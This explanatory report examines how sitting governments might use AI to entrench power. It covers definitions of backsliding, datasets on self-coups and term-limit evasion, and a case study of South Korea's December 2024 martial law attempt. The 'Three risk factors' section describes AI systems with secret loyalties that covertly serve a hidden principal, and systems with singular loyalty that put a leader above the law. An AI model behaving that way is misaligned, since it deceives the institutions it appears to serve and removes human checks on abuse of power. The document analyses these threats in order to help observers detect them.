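# Early Warning Signs That a Sitting Government Is Using AI to Concentrate Power

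## How sitting governments entrench themselves, and where AI comes in

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of democratic institutions by a government that came to office lawfully, usually in small steps. It is harder to recognize than a military coup because the people responsible already hold power and often keep to the letter of the law. Leaders who attempt it have needed many people to cooperate, including officials to issue orders, police and soldiers to enforce them, and workers to keep the economy running. Researchers in law and artificial intelligence (AI) policy have begun to ask how that need changes as AI becomes able to do more of the work.

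### The terms

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines backsliding more broadly, as the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of any political institution that sustains a democracy, which includes military coups. The narrower sense, which excludes coups, is more useful for watching a government already in office. It covers cases such as Senegal between 2006 and 2008, when President Abdoulaye Wade curtailed protest rights, tampered with the electoral calendar and created an upper house dominated by his own appointees.

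Executive aggrandizement is the form of backsliding in which an elected leader removes limits on the executive one at a time, often by legal means. In Turkey in 2010, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a referendum on about two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges of the Constitutional Court. Bermeo pointed out that each such change is either voted on or decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as what the voters wanted.

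A self-coup is a rapid, illegal power grab by a sitting leader against other institutions, such as the legislature or the courts. Alberto Fujimori of Peru carried one out in 1992, and South Korea's president tried and failed in December 2024.

In *Incumbent takeovers*, Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) proposed "incumbent takeover" as an umbrella term for any expansion of power that a sitting leader drives, in a democracy or an autocracy. Their examples include both Viktor Orbán's Hungary and Xi Jinping's China. They grouped such cases because the same methods recur, such as closing a parliament or evading a term limit, and because a long takeover can move a country from one type of regime to another, as Hugo Chávez's did in Venezuela. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, uses the term more narrowly for incremental, quasi-legal steps and treats self-coups as an overlapping category.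 Two datasets that seem to cover the same subject can therefore count different things.

All of these differ from an ordinary coup, in which other members of the elite, mostly officers or officials of the same state, try to topple the sitting leader. Powell and Thyne's (2011) list of coups, which Bermeo drew on, includes only attempts to overthrow the chief executive, so it leaves out presidents who close parliament. For an observer, the main difference is who will raise the alarm. A head of government targeted by an ordinary coup will call for help, but in an incumbent takeover that same person commands the agencies that would normally investigate.

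A successful takeover leaves a government entrenched, meaning much harder to remove or restrain than the law intends. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment, which works through the rules for elections, legislation and constitutional amendment, from functional entrenchment, which leaves those rules alone. Their example of the functional kind is Wisconsin in 2011, where a Republican legislature cut back the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, a mainstay of Democratic campaigns, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. They also warn that the concept has no clear boundary. The definition above refers to what the law intends because some entrenchment is deliberate. Constitutions entrench rights on purpose, and Franklin Roosevelt designed Social Security so that no later politician could scrap it.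 Functional entrenchment matters here because a government that replaces civil servants with software doesn't need to change any electoral rules.

### Why leaders need people

The concern about AI rests on an old observation that rulers depend on other people to govern. Svolik (2012) described two conflicts that authoritarian rulers have to manage, one with the population and one with the elites who help them rule. Boix and Svolik (2009) started from the premise that most dictators do not directly control enough resources to govern alone. These dictators therefore seek the support of notables and agree to share power with them. No independent authority enforces the agreement, so the notables have to rely on their ability to withdraw support.

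Elected leaders have the same need in a milder form. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture that drew partly on his time as a Justice Department attorney, Rozenshtein (2025) argued that the real constraint on US presidents has always been practical rather than constitutional. One person cannot supervise nearly 3 million employees across some 400 agencies. Civil servants stall, misread guidance, or do not know what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders as he had in the army, and that nothing would happen.

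The concern about AI is that it could replace the people a leader needs to carry out orders that exceed the law. Those people have reasons to hesitate, including conscience and the risk that a later government will prosecute them. Some refuse, delay or leak, and a leader who expects this does not give certain orders. If AI systems can do the same work, the leader no longer needs these people's cooperation, and the systems will lack these restraints unless somebody builds in an equivalent.

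The literature is divided on whether governments' AI systems will be built to obey their leaders. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *AI and the Rule of Law*, see every reason to assume that, unless the law requires otherwise, developers will optimize the government's systems for obedience to their principals and ultimately to the president. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, expect more resistance. They think AI systems will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because government and military deployments will attract scrutiny and pressure to make the systems follow the law. They still worry, because leaders have strong motives to push for loyalty and scrutiny weakens in a crisis. The answer may well differ between countries, and observers can sometimes check it by seeing whether contracts and developers' written specifications establish whose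 instructions come first.

The rentier state, which relies more on oil or similar income than on taxes, comes closest to a historical test. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a case in which a government needs its citizens less, becomes more independent of them, and has spare money to keep elites and the military loyal. The comparison supports the general idea but covers only revenue. An oil-rich ruler still needs guards and clerks, and nobody has yet observed a government that could do without them. AI also needs people to build and run it, so some of the government's dependence may shift to them rather than disappear.

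### Three risk factors

In an April 2025 report for the research organization Forethought, Davidson and colleagues named three features of advanced AI that would raise the risk of a coup. The features differ considerably in how openly a head of government could use them.

An AI system has singular loyalty when it puts the instructions of one person or a small group above the law and institutions. A head of government could introduce such systems openly. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI will be deployed throughout the executive branch and will put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks for legality. The press protests and officials resign, but the courts let the plan go ahead. Such a leader would not need an unusual argument, because heads of government have lawful authority over the executive and a commander-in-chief expects military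 equipment to obey.

A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while advancing someone else's interests. Davidson and colleagues think executives at AI companies are the most likely to try this, because they control how the models are made, although a government official could also arrange it. In 2025, the researchers judged that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent system undetected would be very difficult, but that automating AI research would make it much easier.

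Exclusive access means that a few people can use far stronger AI capabilities than everyone else, in fields such as hacking, persuasion and strategic planning. A head of government could get this access openly, by demanding it on national-security grounds or by moving the most advanced AI development into a single state project. The public would know about the arrangement but might never learn what the systems could do or what the leader asked them to do.

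The report considered AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and said that all three factors required systems much more advanced than those of April 2025. Singular and secret loyalty also require a government or an army to have deployed the systems. A year later, O'Keefe and colleagues described less extreme dangers, and thought that many of them needed only AI that already existed or was under active development.

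*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government, while routes involving only the leader of an AI company come to about 8 percent. The author says these are gut estimates combined with a simple model, and the figures are too rough to rely on. The reasoning for ranking heads of government as the greater risk is stronger. A company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it, whereas a head of government already commands those means.

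### The executive against the other branches

O'Keefe and colleagues' central hypothesis is that, unless policy pushes the other way, further advances in AI will probably strengthen the executive branch at the expense of the legislature and the courts. They give several reasons. Data centers and model weights (the files that make up a trained model) are easier to bring under central control than the skills of millions of people. The executive can act as one body, while Congress has to assemble a majority first. The executive also has more tasks to which it could apply AI.

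Rozenshtein had earlier set out five mechanisms. Four widen what a president can do: more frequent emergencies, near-total enforcement of laws that officials used to enforce selectively, government messaging on a scale that drowns out other voices, and national-security systems too secret and too opaque for Congress or the courts to examine. The fifth is control over the executive branch itself. Officials could train what Rozenshtein calls a "cognitive proxy", a model that learns a president's preferences from speeches and orders, and have it apply them to decisions the president has never heard of.

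This has mostly not happened yet. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that state-of-the-art AI has not yet fundamentally transformed the US executive branch. Governments adopt software slowly and clumsily, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect them to keep lagging behind private firms. In the concrete case in Rozenshtein's lecture, AI helped to sort staff but did not replace them. He says that in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used Llama 2, a Meta model, to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation.

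O'Keefe and colleagues also do not treat a stronger executive as bad in itself. None of the three thinks AI should be kept out of public administration, and they accept that a president who can carry out a program may be more responsive to the voters who chose it. The hypothesis also allows for an exception, since legislators and judges can use AI too, and it concerns only the United States. In a parliamentary system, the government normally has a majority in the legislature already, so limiting its power depends more on the courts and the civil service, which deserve more attention from observers there.

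### Loss of control that nobody intends

The entrenchment that political scientists study is deliberate. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different danger, in which people lose influence over the state "without any coordinated power-seeking". Each step has an ordinary justification, such as a ministry automating to save money or an army automating because a rival has. As AI produces more of the economy's output, tax revenue depends less on citizens' work. As it takes over policing and administration, the state depends less on people who might object. Elections continue, but politicians look to AI systems for advice on what to legislate and even on what the law is, until both citizens and politicians have little say in the important decisions.

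From outside, both processes can look like fewer officials and more decisions that nobody can explain. The best way to tell them apart is to ask who gains. If automation leaves the head of government with more discretion and the courts, auditors and opposition with less, deliberate entrenchment is the better explanation. It is a poor explanation if ministers are losing control along with everyone else. A case can change from one to the other, however. A government that automates its tax office for sound reasons leaves the system to its successors, and Davidson and colleagues think it most plausible that a leader who eventually seizes power will have wanted much less at first. Observers who wait for proof of intent may therefore recognise entrenchment too late.

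*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual account because such scenarios assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose influence. This assumption is a weakness, because people who are losing their place may still be able to slow the technology that displaces them. The criticism applies less to deliberate entrenchment, where a leader needs only enough automation to bypass the particular people who would have refused to cooperate.

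### Who watches, and what makes a sign early

No single group sees all of this. Legislators can ask for contracts and budgets and call officials to testify. Judges see only the cases that people bring, but they learn quickly whether the government obeys their orders. Journalists and inspectors general, the watchdogs within US agencies, depend on sources inside the state. Democracy monitors such as Freedom House compare many countries on a common scale, which helps correct local observers' sense that everything is unprecedented, but their periodic ratings arrive after the events. Staff at AI companies, who are new to this list, may know what a government customer has asked a model to do and whether it wanted safeguards removed. One of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimate is a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company, whose employees could then be among the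 first to know.

These people look for indicators, which are observable facts, defined in advance, that are more common when entrenchment is under way than when it is not. An indicator is early, or has lead time, if it appears well before the change becomes hard to reverse. In Turkey, a 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months, Bermeo reports, more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. The removals were obvious, but by then much of the damage to the courts was done. An earlier sign was the 2010 referendum that gave the president most of the appointments to the Constitutional Court.

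It was also far more ambiguous. Many of Erdoğan's measures weakened military and civilian elites whose own democratic credentials were poor, and even critics saw "a democratizing edge" in those measures. Early signs tend to be ambiguous in this way. The earlier a sign appears, the more innocent explanations it has, so observers get more warning but are less certain what the sign means.

With AI, the early signs probably lie in procurement terms and staffing plans, which exist before a system is in use. If a government has ordered software that puts the leader's instructions above the law, it can still cancel the order, or a court can block it. But once the officials the software replaces have moved to other jobs, a successor who wants to restore the old arrangement has nobody to do the work.

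## Start from the record: how often leaders have done this, and how long it took

To catch entrenchment early, an observer needs to know how long leaders have usually taken and which institutions they targeted first. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016 and finds that they most often ended in a coup or in a transformation guided by the incumbent. Such a transformation can also lead towards democracy, so the finding is only a rough guide to power grabs.

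### What the datasets count

Four newer datasets deal directly with power grabs. Two are the lists by Goldsmith and by Baturo and Tolstrup. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024), a doctoral thesis, provides a third. It counts "autocoups", in which leaders use extra-constitutional means to stay in office beyond their original limit. John Chin and Joe Wright, two scholars of authoritarian politics, described the fourth in Asia Times in December 2024.

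| Dataset | What it counts | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith | Self-coups, which must be rapid and illegal | 1950–2022 | 147 events |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | Incumbent takeovers, sudden or gradual, in democracies and autocracies | 1918–2019 | 495 events by 279 leaders in 132 countries |
| Zhu | Autocoups, which must extend the leader's time in office | 1945–2023 | 83 attempts in 63 countries, 64 of them successful |
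| Chin and Wright in Asia Times | Self-coups by democratically elected leaders | 1945–2024 | 46 attempts |

Baturo and Tolstrup's total is the largest because their definition is the broadest, their period is the longest and they count several events by the same leader. Zhu counts only attempts to stay in office longer. Of the 279 cases taken from Baturo and Tolstrup, Zhu dropped 229 in which the leader gained power without trying to stay longer, kept the other 50 and added 33 from other sources. Zhu's definition leaves out much of what an observer would worry about. It could miss a prime minister who took over the courts and the broadcasters, because prime ministers usually have no term limit to break. Of the 30 attempts that Zhu found in democracies, 29 took place in presidential systems.

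The researchers also disagree about whether to count legal changes. Chin and Wright leave out Evo Morales of Bolivia, who got around a term limit in 2017, because the courts approved the change. Zhu counts formally legal changes if the incumbent is the main beneficiary. Goldsmith set aside 90 further incidents that did not fully meet the criteria for a self-coup, and found that earlier datasets differed even on where and when self-coups had happened.

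Researchers can date the same case differently. Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in 1992, but Zhu dates the autocoup to the 1993 constitutional change that let Fujimori run again. Anyone who tested an indicator against the later date could credit it with months of warning even if it appeared only after Congress had closed.

### How often they succeeded

Zhu puts the success rate of autocoups at 77 percent, compared with about 50 percent for ordinary coups. Chin and Wright put the success rate of self-coups by elected leaders at more than 80 percent.

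The success rate of autocoups varies by method. The most common method in Zhu's data, changing the rules to permit re-election, succeeded in 26 of 37 attempts. All ten leaders who tried to remove term limits altogether succeeded, as did all seven who sought to be declared leader for life and all eight who tried to delay or cancel elections. Lengthening the term and granting a single leader a one-time extension each worked in four of five cases. Installing a figurehead worked in all three cases, but moving supreme authority to a new office worked in only two of four. Leaders who refused to accept an election defeat did worst. Zhu's table lists three such attempts, all failures, although Zhu writes in the accompanying text that one of four succeeded.

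The most flagrant methods never failed. Zhu argues that this is because leaders use them only when they already control the courts, the legislature and the security forces. If so, a proposal to abolish term limits is a late sign, because it comes after the decisive contest over those institutions.

These rates probably overstate a leader's chances, because a president who sounds out the party, meets resistance and drops the idea leaves nothing for researchers to record. Most methods also have very few cases.

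When an autocoup succeeds, its effects tend to last. Zhu found that scores on Polity V, an index of democracy, fell after an autocoup and were still down two years later. After ordinary coups, scores fell sharply but usually recovered within two years.

### How long it took

The best evidence on the pace of gradual takeovers comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate countries. Its annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), finds that deep declines in recent decades have typically taken about ten years. V-Dem classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy, a country whose multiparty elections are not free and fair, eight years after Viktor Orbán took office in 2010. Mexico reached the same classification six years after Andrés Manuel López Obrador's election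 in 2018, although its score is close enough to the line that it might still be a democracy. According to Re: Russia, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, has observed that today's declines are much slower than those of the twentieth century.

A warning would have been useful for only part of this time. In El Salvador, according to CIVICUS's *Autocracy by legal means* (2026), Nayib Bukele won a free and fair election in 2019. In 2021 his party won a legislative supermajority and used it to replace the attorney general and the judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber. The new judges reinterpreted the ban on consecutive terms, Bukele won again in 2024, and in July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits. The whole process took six years, but the judges who could have ruled against the later steps were replaced after two, so a warning in 2023 would have come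 too late to protect the court.

Some declines are much faster. Nord and colleagues found that only six countries since 2000 have had a larger one-year drop on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index than the United States had in 2025. Five of those drops came from military coups and the sixth from Kais Saied's self-coup in Tunisia. A self-coup can also come with almost no public warning, as South Korea's did in December 2024. The useful signs of a sudden attempt are probably in preparations that few outsiders can see.

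The ratings arrive late. V-Dem looks for yearly falls of more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and confirms an episode of "autocratization" (any decline in democracy, including one that makes an autocracy harsher) only when the falls add up to more than 0.1. It then backdates the episode to the first fall. Cambodia first appeared on the list in the 2026 report, with a decline that V-Dem dates from 2015. This caution helps researchers avoid false alarms, but an observer cannot treat the backdated start as something people knew at the time.

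A democratic decline does not always start when the leader people associate with it takes office. V-Dem dates India's decline from 2009, five years before Narendra Modi became prime minister. An observer should therefore not mix durations counted from the start of a decline with those counted from the day a leader took office.

### Which institutions fall first

In gradual cases, oversight within the state tends to weaken first. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) compared 31 measures in pairs across 69 episodes between 1900 and 2021 to see which tended to fall first. Horizontal accountability, meaning oversight by other state bodies such as legislatures and courts, fell first. Diagonal accountability, meaning oversight by the media and civil society, followed. Vertical accountability, which voters exercise through elections and parties,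 fell last. The pattern was clearer in recent decades and in countries with little earlier experience of democracy.

Nord and colleagues seem to disagree, since they call freedom of expression "often the first 'domino' to fall". Their figures, however, measure how common each kind of decline is, not which comes first. Among the 44 countries that V-Dem now lists as autocratizing, government censorship of the media has worsened in 32 and repression of civil society in 30. The legislature's ability to investigate the government has weakened in 20, and elections have become less free and fair in 20. Sato and colleagues' comparison is better evidence on order because it was designed to measure it, but an observer would be unwise to ignore early pressure on journalists.

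In both sources, elections usually hold up longer than other institutions. Nord and colleagues found that the measure of legislative constraints on the US president fell by a third in 2025, while the electoral measures stayed stable. In *Keeping the Democratic Façade*, Lührmann and Lindberg (2018) describe contemporary autocratization as "a game of deception", and a leader who wants to look democratic has good reason to interfere with elections last. A clean election count is therefore weak reassurance if the courts and the legislature have already lost their independence.

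The order is an average, and some countries depart from it. Peru has been declining since 2021 under seven successive presidents, and some scholars blame its legislature rather than its executive. The sample also depends on how researchers define an episode. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, covers one more year but uses 63 episodes instead of 69.

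Sudden attempts have similar targets. Chin and Wright report that over half of self-coup attempts in democracies are aimed at the judiciary or the legislature, and around 40 percent at elections or their winners. About a fifth suspend or annul the constitution. Only a quarter involve a declaration of emergency, so an observer who waits for one would miss most attempts.

### Term limits

Evasion of term limits is the easiest kind of takeover to track because the rule is written down and the date it should take effect is known years ahead. Latin American constitutions have long relied on such limits. Simón Bolívar warned in 1819 that leaving one citizen in power for long led to tyranny, but by 1826 he was praising the idea of a president for life.

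Freedom House's *Overstaying Their Welcome* (2026) counts at least 36 countries whose current heads of state have changed the rules to stay in power or benefited from such a change. In 2025, presidents in six countries, including Chad, Djibouti and El Salvador, made it possible to stay in office longer.

Their methods differ in how visible they are:

- In Djibouti, parliament removed the presidential age limit of 75 in October 2025. Ismaïl Omar Guelleh, aged 78, won a sixth term six months later with an official 97.8 percent of the vote.
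- Zimbabwe kept its two-term limit. An amendment signed in July 2026 instead lengthened terms from five to seven years, postponed the 2028 election to 2030 and gave parliament the choice of president.
- Kazakhstan also kept its limit but exempted the "First President", Nursultan Nazarbayev.
- In Russia in 2008, Vladimir Putin obeyed the limit, became prime minister and kept effective power while Dmitry Medvedev held the presidency.

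A search for abolished term limits would find at most the first of these. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, says the legal route attracts leaders partly because it avoids the international penalties that follow a coup.

Over 85 percent of the presidents in Freedom House's count govern countries that it rates Not Free, and the rest govern countries rated Partly Free. Freedom House takes this as a sign that democratic institutions tend to protect against evasion. They probably do, but the ratings describe these countries as they are now, and some became less free partly because a leader refused to leave. Zhu classified countries by their regime in the period of the attempt and found that 36 percent of autocoup attempts took place in democracies, so observers in freer countries have little reason to be reassured by the 85 percent figure.

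A change to term limits also does not prove that a leader will stay for good. Of the 22 Latin American cases in Zhu's data, 14 were attempts to allow re-election, and nine of those succeeded. Several of these presidents, including Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, served a second term and left. Attempts to go beyond two terms met more resistance. Argentina's Carlos Menem won the right to a second term, but in 1999 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected his argument that his first term should not count. Nicaragua's Supreme Court let Daniel Ortega run in 2011, and the legislature abolished term limits in 2014. The two leaders wanted much the same thing, so the court's independence was a better guide to the outcome than the request itself.

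### The dispute over measurement

Most of the evidence on gradual decline rests on expert judgment, but the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argue that objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show little global backsliding. If they are right, some of the decline in expert ratings may come from experts growing stricter or more pessimistic.

Researchers who use expert ratings reply that objective indicators miss subtle change. El Salvador supports this view. Bukele won real elections, and a count of incumbents' defeats would not have registered the replacement of the judges in 2021. Objective indicators can also miss election fraud. Zhu treats a vote share above 90 percent as a sign of rigging. Anyone can apply this rule, but it identified only one case in 78 years. It would not flag the results of a little over 80 percent that Alexander Lukashenko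 of Belarus has frequently claimed.

In V-Dem's latest figures, the size of the decline in democracy also depends on whether countries are weighted by population. If every country counts equally, the average level of democracy has fallen by 10 percent since its peak in 2012 and is back to its 1995 level. If countries are weighted by population, it has fallen by 30 percent since 2003 and is back to its 1978 level, largely because India and other populous countries have become less democratic. At the end of 2025, V-Dem counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. It found democracy declining in 44 countries, down from a record 50 in 2021, and 18 countries becoming more democratic.

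V-Dem's margin of error runs from 74 to 95 democracies, a range that includes the 2016 peak of 95. Our World in Data (2022), in an article updated in April 2026, compared the leading approaches and concluded that the world has become substantially less democratic, but that the extent of the decline is also "uncertain and limited", which seems fair. Little and Meng's criticism is a good reason to doubt precise global totals, but a weaker reason to doubt a large democratic decline in one country when dated events, such as the removal of judges, support it.

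Someone watching a single government needs a measure that would detect a change there in time, more than they need the global trend. Objective facts are harder for a government to dismiss as opinion than expert ratings are. Experts can notice that a court has become timid before it loses any formal power, but their ratings come out once a year, and V-Dem revises its past scores with each edition.

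Of the 44 countries V-Dem lists as now in decline, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and democracy has already broken down in 15 of those (54 percent). This rate is not a forecast for a new case, because eight of the surviving democracies joined the list only this year or last and may decline further. The list also leaves out countries whose decline has ended, either because they recovered, as Mauritius did, or because autocracy is now firmly established, as in Russia.

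### How far the record applies to AI

None of these cases involved a government that could replace most of its officials with software. The three lists that cover every leader in their scope end in 2019, 2022 and 2023. V-Dem's ratings run to the end of 2025, but its democracy indices do not separate the effects of AI from the effects of everything else a government does.

The record is most useful for showing which institutions leaders attack. A president with an automated civil service would still face judges who can declare an order illegal and legislators who can withhold money. The president would still have reason to weaken them first, so early pressure on courts and legislatures should remain a useful warning sign.

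The historical record is less useful on timing. A typical decline takes a decade, and part of that time presumably goes into finding loyal people, placing them and waiting for others to leave. AI could shorten that part, although nobody has measured how long it takes. Constitutional amendments and elections would still follow their usual schedules. An observer should therefore treat the historical intervals as the most time available and plan for less. A fast decline would not by itself show that AI was responsible. The American decline of 2025 was exceptionally fast, but it happened before AI had replaced federal officials on any large scale.

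The past success rates may not hold either, and it is hard to predict whether they would rise or fall. Leaders who need fewer people to cooperate should find it easier to succeed. But weaker leaders who would once have been deterred might also try, and some of them would fail.

AI could also change the order of the steps. Impartial public administration has worsened in 21 of V-Dem's 44 declining countries, about as many as have seen their elections deteriorate. In the past, a leader who wanted a compliant civil service had to dismiss or transfer people, which left a record of names and dates. If a ministry instead leaves posts empty as staff retire and gives the work to an AI system controlled by the leader's office, the administration could lose its independence before the courts do, with no dismissals for the experts to notice.

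## Find the checks that stopped past attempts

Success rates do not explain why a particular attempt failed. To find out, an observer can list the acts the leader needed in that case, who had to perform each one, who did not perform theirs, and what followed. A check mattered if the attempt would probably have gone differently without it. Every power grab draws many objections, and most of them do not meet this test.

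### South Korea, 3 to 4 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol, who faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly, declared martial law on television at 22:27 on 3 December. The martial law decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. But a South Korean president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members vote to end it (Reuters, *South Korea's short-lived martial law*), so the attempt depended on preventing that vote.

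Yoon needed many people's help that night. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names officers and officials who withheld it. The table combines that account with what courts and witnesses have since said.

| What Yoon needed | Who had to do it | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet approval | Prime minister and ministers | Heard a brief explanation but did not sign | Yoon went ahead without them |
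| Flights over Seoul for special forces | Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace | Refused three times because nobody would explain the purpose | Troops arrived about 40 minutes late |
| A sealed Assembly | National police chief Cho Ji-ho | Ordered the blockade | Many lawmakers climbed in, some never got through |
| Removal of lawmakers | Special forces and capital defence troops | Entered the building, but several commanders held their units back | The vote went ahead |
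| Arrest of politicians | Cho and Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service | Did not carry out the order | The politicians stayed free |
| Seizure of the election commission's servers | Military counterintelligence and other troops | Seven legal officers objected, but troops occupied the building | Troops took staff phones and filmed the computer systems |
| Power and water cuts at critical media | Police and fire services | Took no action | Coverage continued |

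Colonel Kim caused the first delay at 22:46 by turning down the helicopters' first request. The helicopters reached the Assembly at about 23:40, more than an hour after the declaration. According to a retired general cited in The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis*, field commanders had received only broad instructions, such as to occupy the Assembly. These vague orders made it easier to stall, because an officer could hold up the operation by asking an ordinary question about its purpose.

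Lawmakers used the time to get into the Assembly. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, began a live stream at around 22:50 on his way there and asked citizens to come. Police had closed the entrances by 23:04, so Lee and the speaker climbed over the fence. Outside, some people stood in front of armoured vehicles, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*.

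Soldiers broke second-floor windows and entered the main building at about 00:45. ICONnect, the blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law, reported that staff met them with fire extinguishers while television channels, YouTube and personal accounts broadcast the scene live. The session to end martial law opened three minutes after the soldiers entered.

Around this time, Yoon called the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, and asked him to have the troops break down the door and drag the lawmakers out. Kwak told lawmakers the following week that he had not done it, according to ABC News' *A look at the events that led up to the detention*. The head of the capital defence command, Lee Jin-woo, later testified that he had received a similar order, as Asia Business Daily's *Former Capital Defense Commander Jinwoo Lee* reported. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in that command, had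 told troops not to cross the bridge to the Assembly.

At about 01:02, the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, with only 18 of the votes coming from Yoon's party. Soldiers at the Assembly began to withdraw within about ten minutes, acting on the vote more than three hours before Yoon accepted it. He announced the end of martial law at 04:27, and the cabinet formally lifted it three minutes later.

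Accounts differ on which check stopped Yoon's attempt. The Diplomat emphasizes disobedience by lower-ranking soldiers. GIGA (2025), a report from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, says that loyalists in crucial commands supported Yoon and that the attempt failed only because opposition parties and civil society resisted quickly and together. In the translation published as *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to both citizens' resistance and "the passive performance of duties by the military and police".

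The court's explanation fits the sequence best. A delay of 40 minutes would have achieved little if the lawmakers had stayed at home, and a crowd with fire extinguishers could not have held off soldiers who were willing to shoot. By comparison, troops took control of the election commission's offices that same night, where they faced no crowd like the one at the Assembly and no lawmakers who could vote to end martial law. Soldiers were reluctant in some places, but the army as a whole did not refuse orders.

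### What the courts did afterwards

Removing Yoon took another four months. The first impeachment vote, on 7 December, failed because the governing party's boycott left the Assembly without a quorum. A week later the Assembly impeached Yoon by 204 votes to 85, with 12 members of Yoon's party in favour, according to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment*. Presidential guards blocked investigators' first attempt to arrest Yoon, who remained at the official residence until 15 January.

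The Constitutional Court removed Yoon unanimously on 4 April 2025, but three dissents would have kept him in office. Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that removal needs six votes and that the court had only eight of its nine judges, two of whom were due to retire two weeks later.

The criminal cases are still going on. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. The special counsel has asked for the death penalty on appeal (The Korea Times, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*, 2026). The ruling is due on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026). Another sentence became final in July, when the Supreme Court upheld seven years in prison for offences that included bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the proclamation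 and using guards to resist arrest (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut a separate sentence against Yoon from 30 years to 23. He was charged with sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Judges have also ruled against the prosecution. In November the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's acquittal on a perjury charge, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court upholds acquittal of ex-President Yoon on perjury charges* (2026).

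These rulings came too late to stop the attempt. They may deter people from obeying a similar order in future, because officers who helped this time have also gone to prison. The former counterintelligence commander, Yeo In-hyung, was sentenced to ten years in the drone case alone.

### Does military backing decide the outcome?

The best-known explanation for why self-coups succeed or fail concerns the armed forces. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) identified 31 self-coups between 1951 and 2021. Leaders succeeded in 18 of the 21 that began under dictatorships but in only two of the seven in presidential democracies. The success rate in presidential democracies is far below the rate Chin and Wright found in their longer list of attempts by elected leaders.

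The three researchers then compared nine cases in countries that were at least minimally democratic. In Pakistan, Uruguay and Peru, the army supported the leader, who closed the legislature. In Indonesia, Gambia and Ecuador, the army refused and the leader lost office. The exception was El Salvador, where Nayib Bukele entered the legislature in 2020 with about 50 armed soldiers and police to demand a loan, but backed down after the Supreme Court ruled against the move. He remained president and the takeover of the court followed a year later, so a failed attempt is less reassuring if the leader stays in office.

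Peru's armed forces helped one president close Congress but refused to support another who tried. In April 1992 Alberto Fujimori, whose party held few seats in Congress, closed it while soldiers surrounded the building with tanks and kept lawmakers out. On 7 December 2022 Pedro Castillo announced the dissolution of Congress a few hours before it was due to vote on removing him. Ministers resigned, and the armed forces and police said jointly that they would not support a breach of the constitution. Within about two hours Congress had removed Castillo by 101 votes to 6, and police arrested him that afternoon.

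Fujimori's move also had around 80 percent support in polls, while Castillo was deeply unpopular. The generals may have been responding partly to public opinion, so the army's choice may not be a fully separate cause.

Tunisia also fits the finding. On 25 July 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament and dismissed the prime minister, and soldiers turned its speaker away at the gates. Crowds celebrated, because many Tunisians blamed parliament for the country's troubles. The emergency article Saied invoked required parliament to stay in session and, after 30 days, let lawmakers ask the Constitutional Court to review the emergency. But the court did not exist, because the parties had never agreed on its judges.

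In March 2022, 116 of the 217 members of Tunisia's parliament met online and voted to cancel President Saied's emergency measures. He dissolved parliament the same day. South Korea's Assembly also voted by a majority of its members, and the main difference was that soldiers there acted on the vote.

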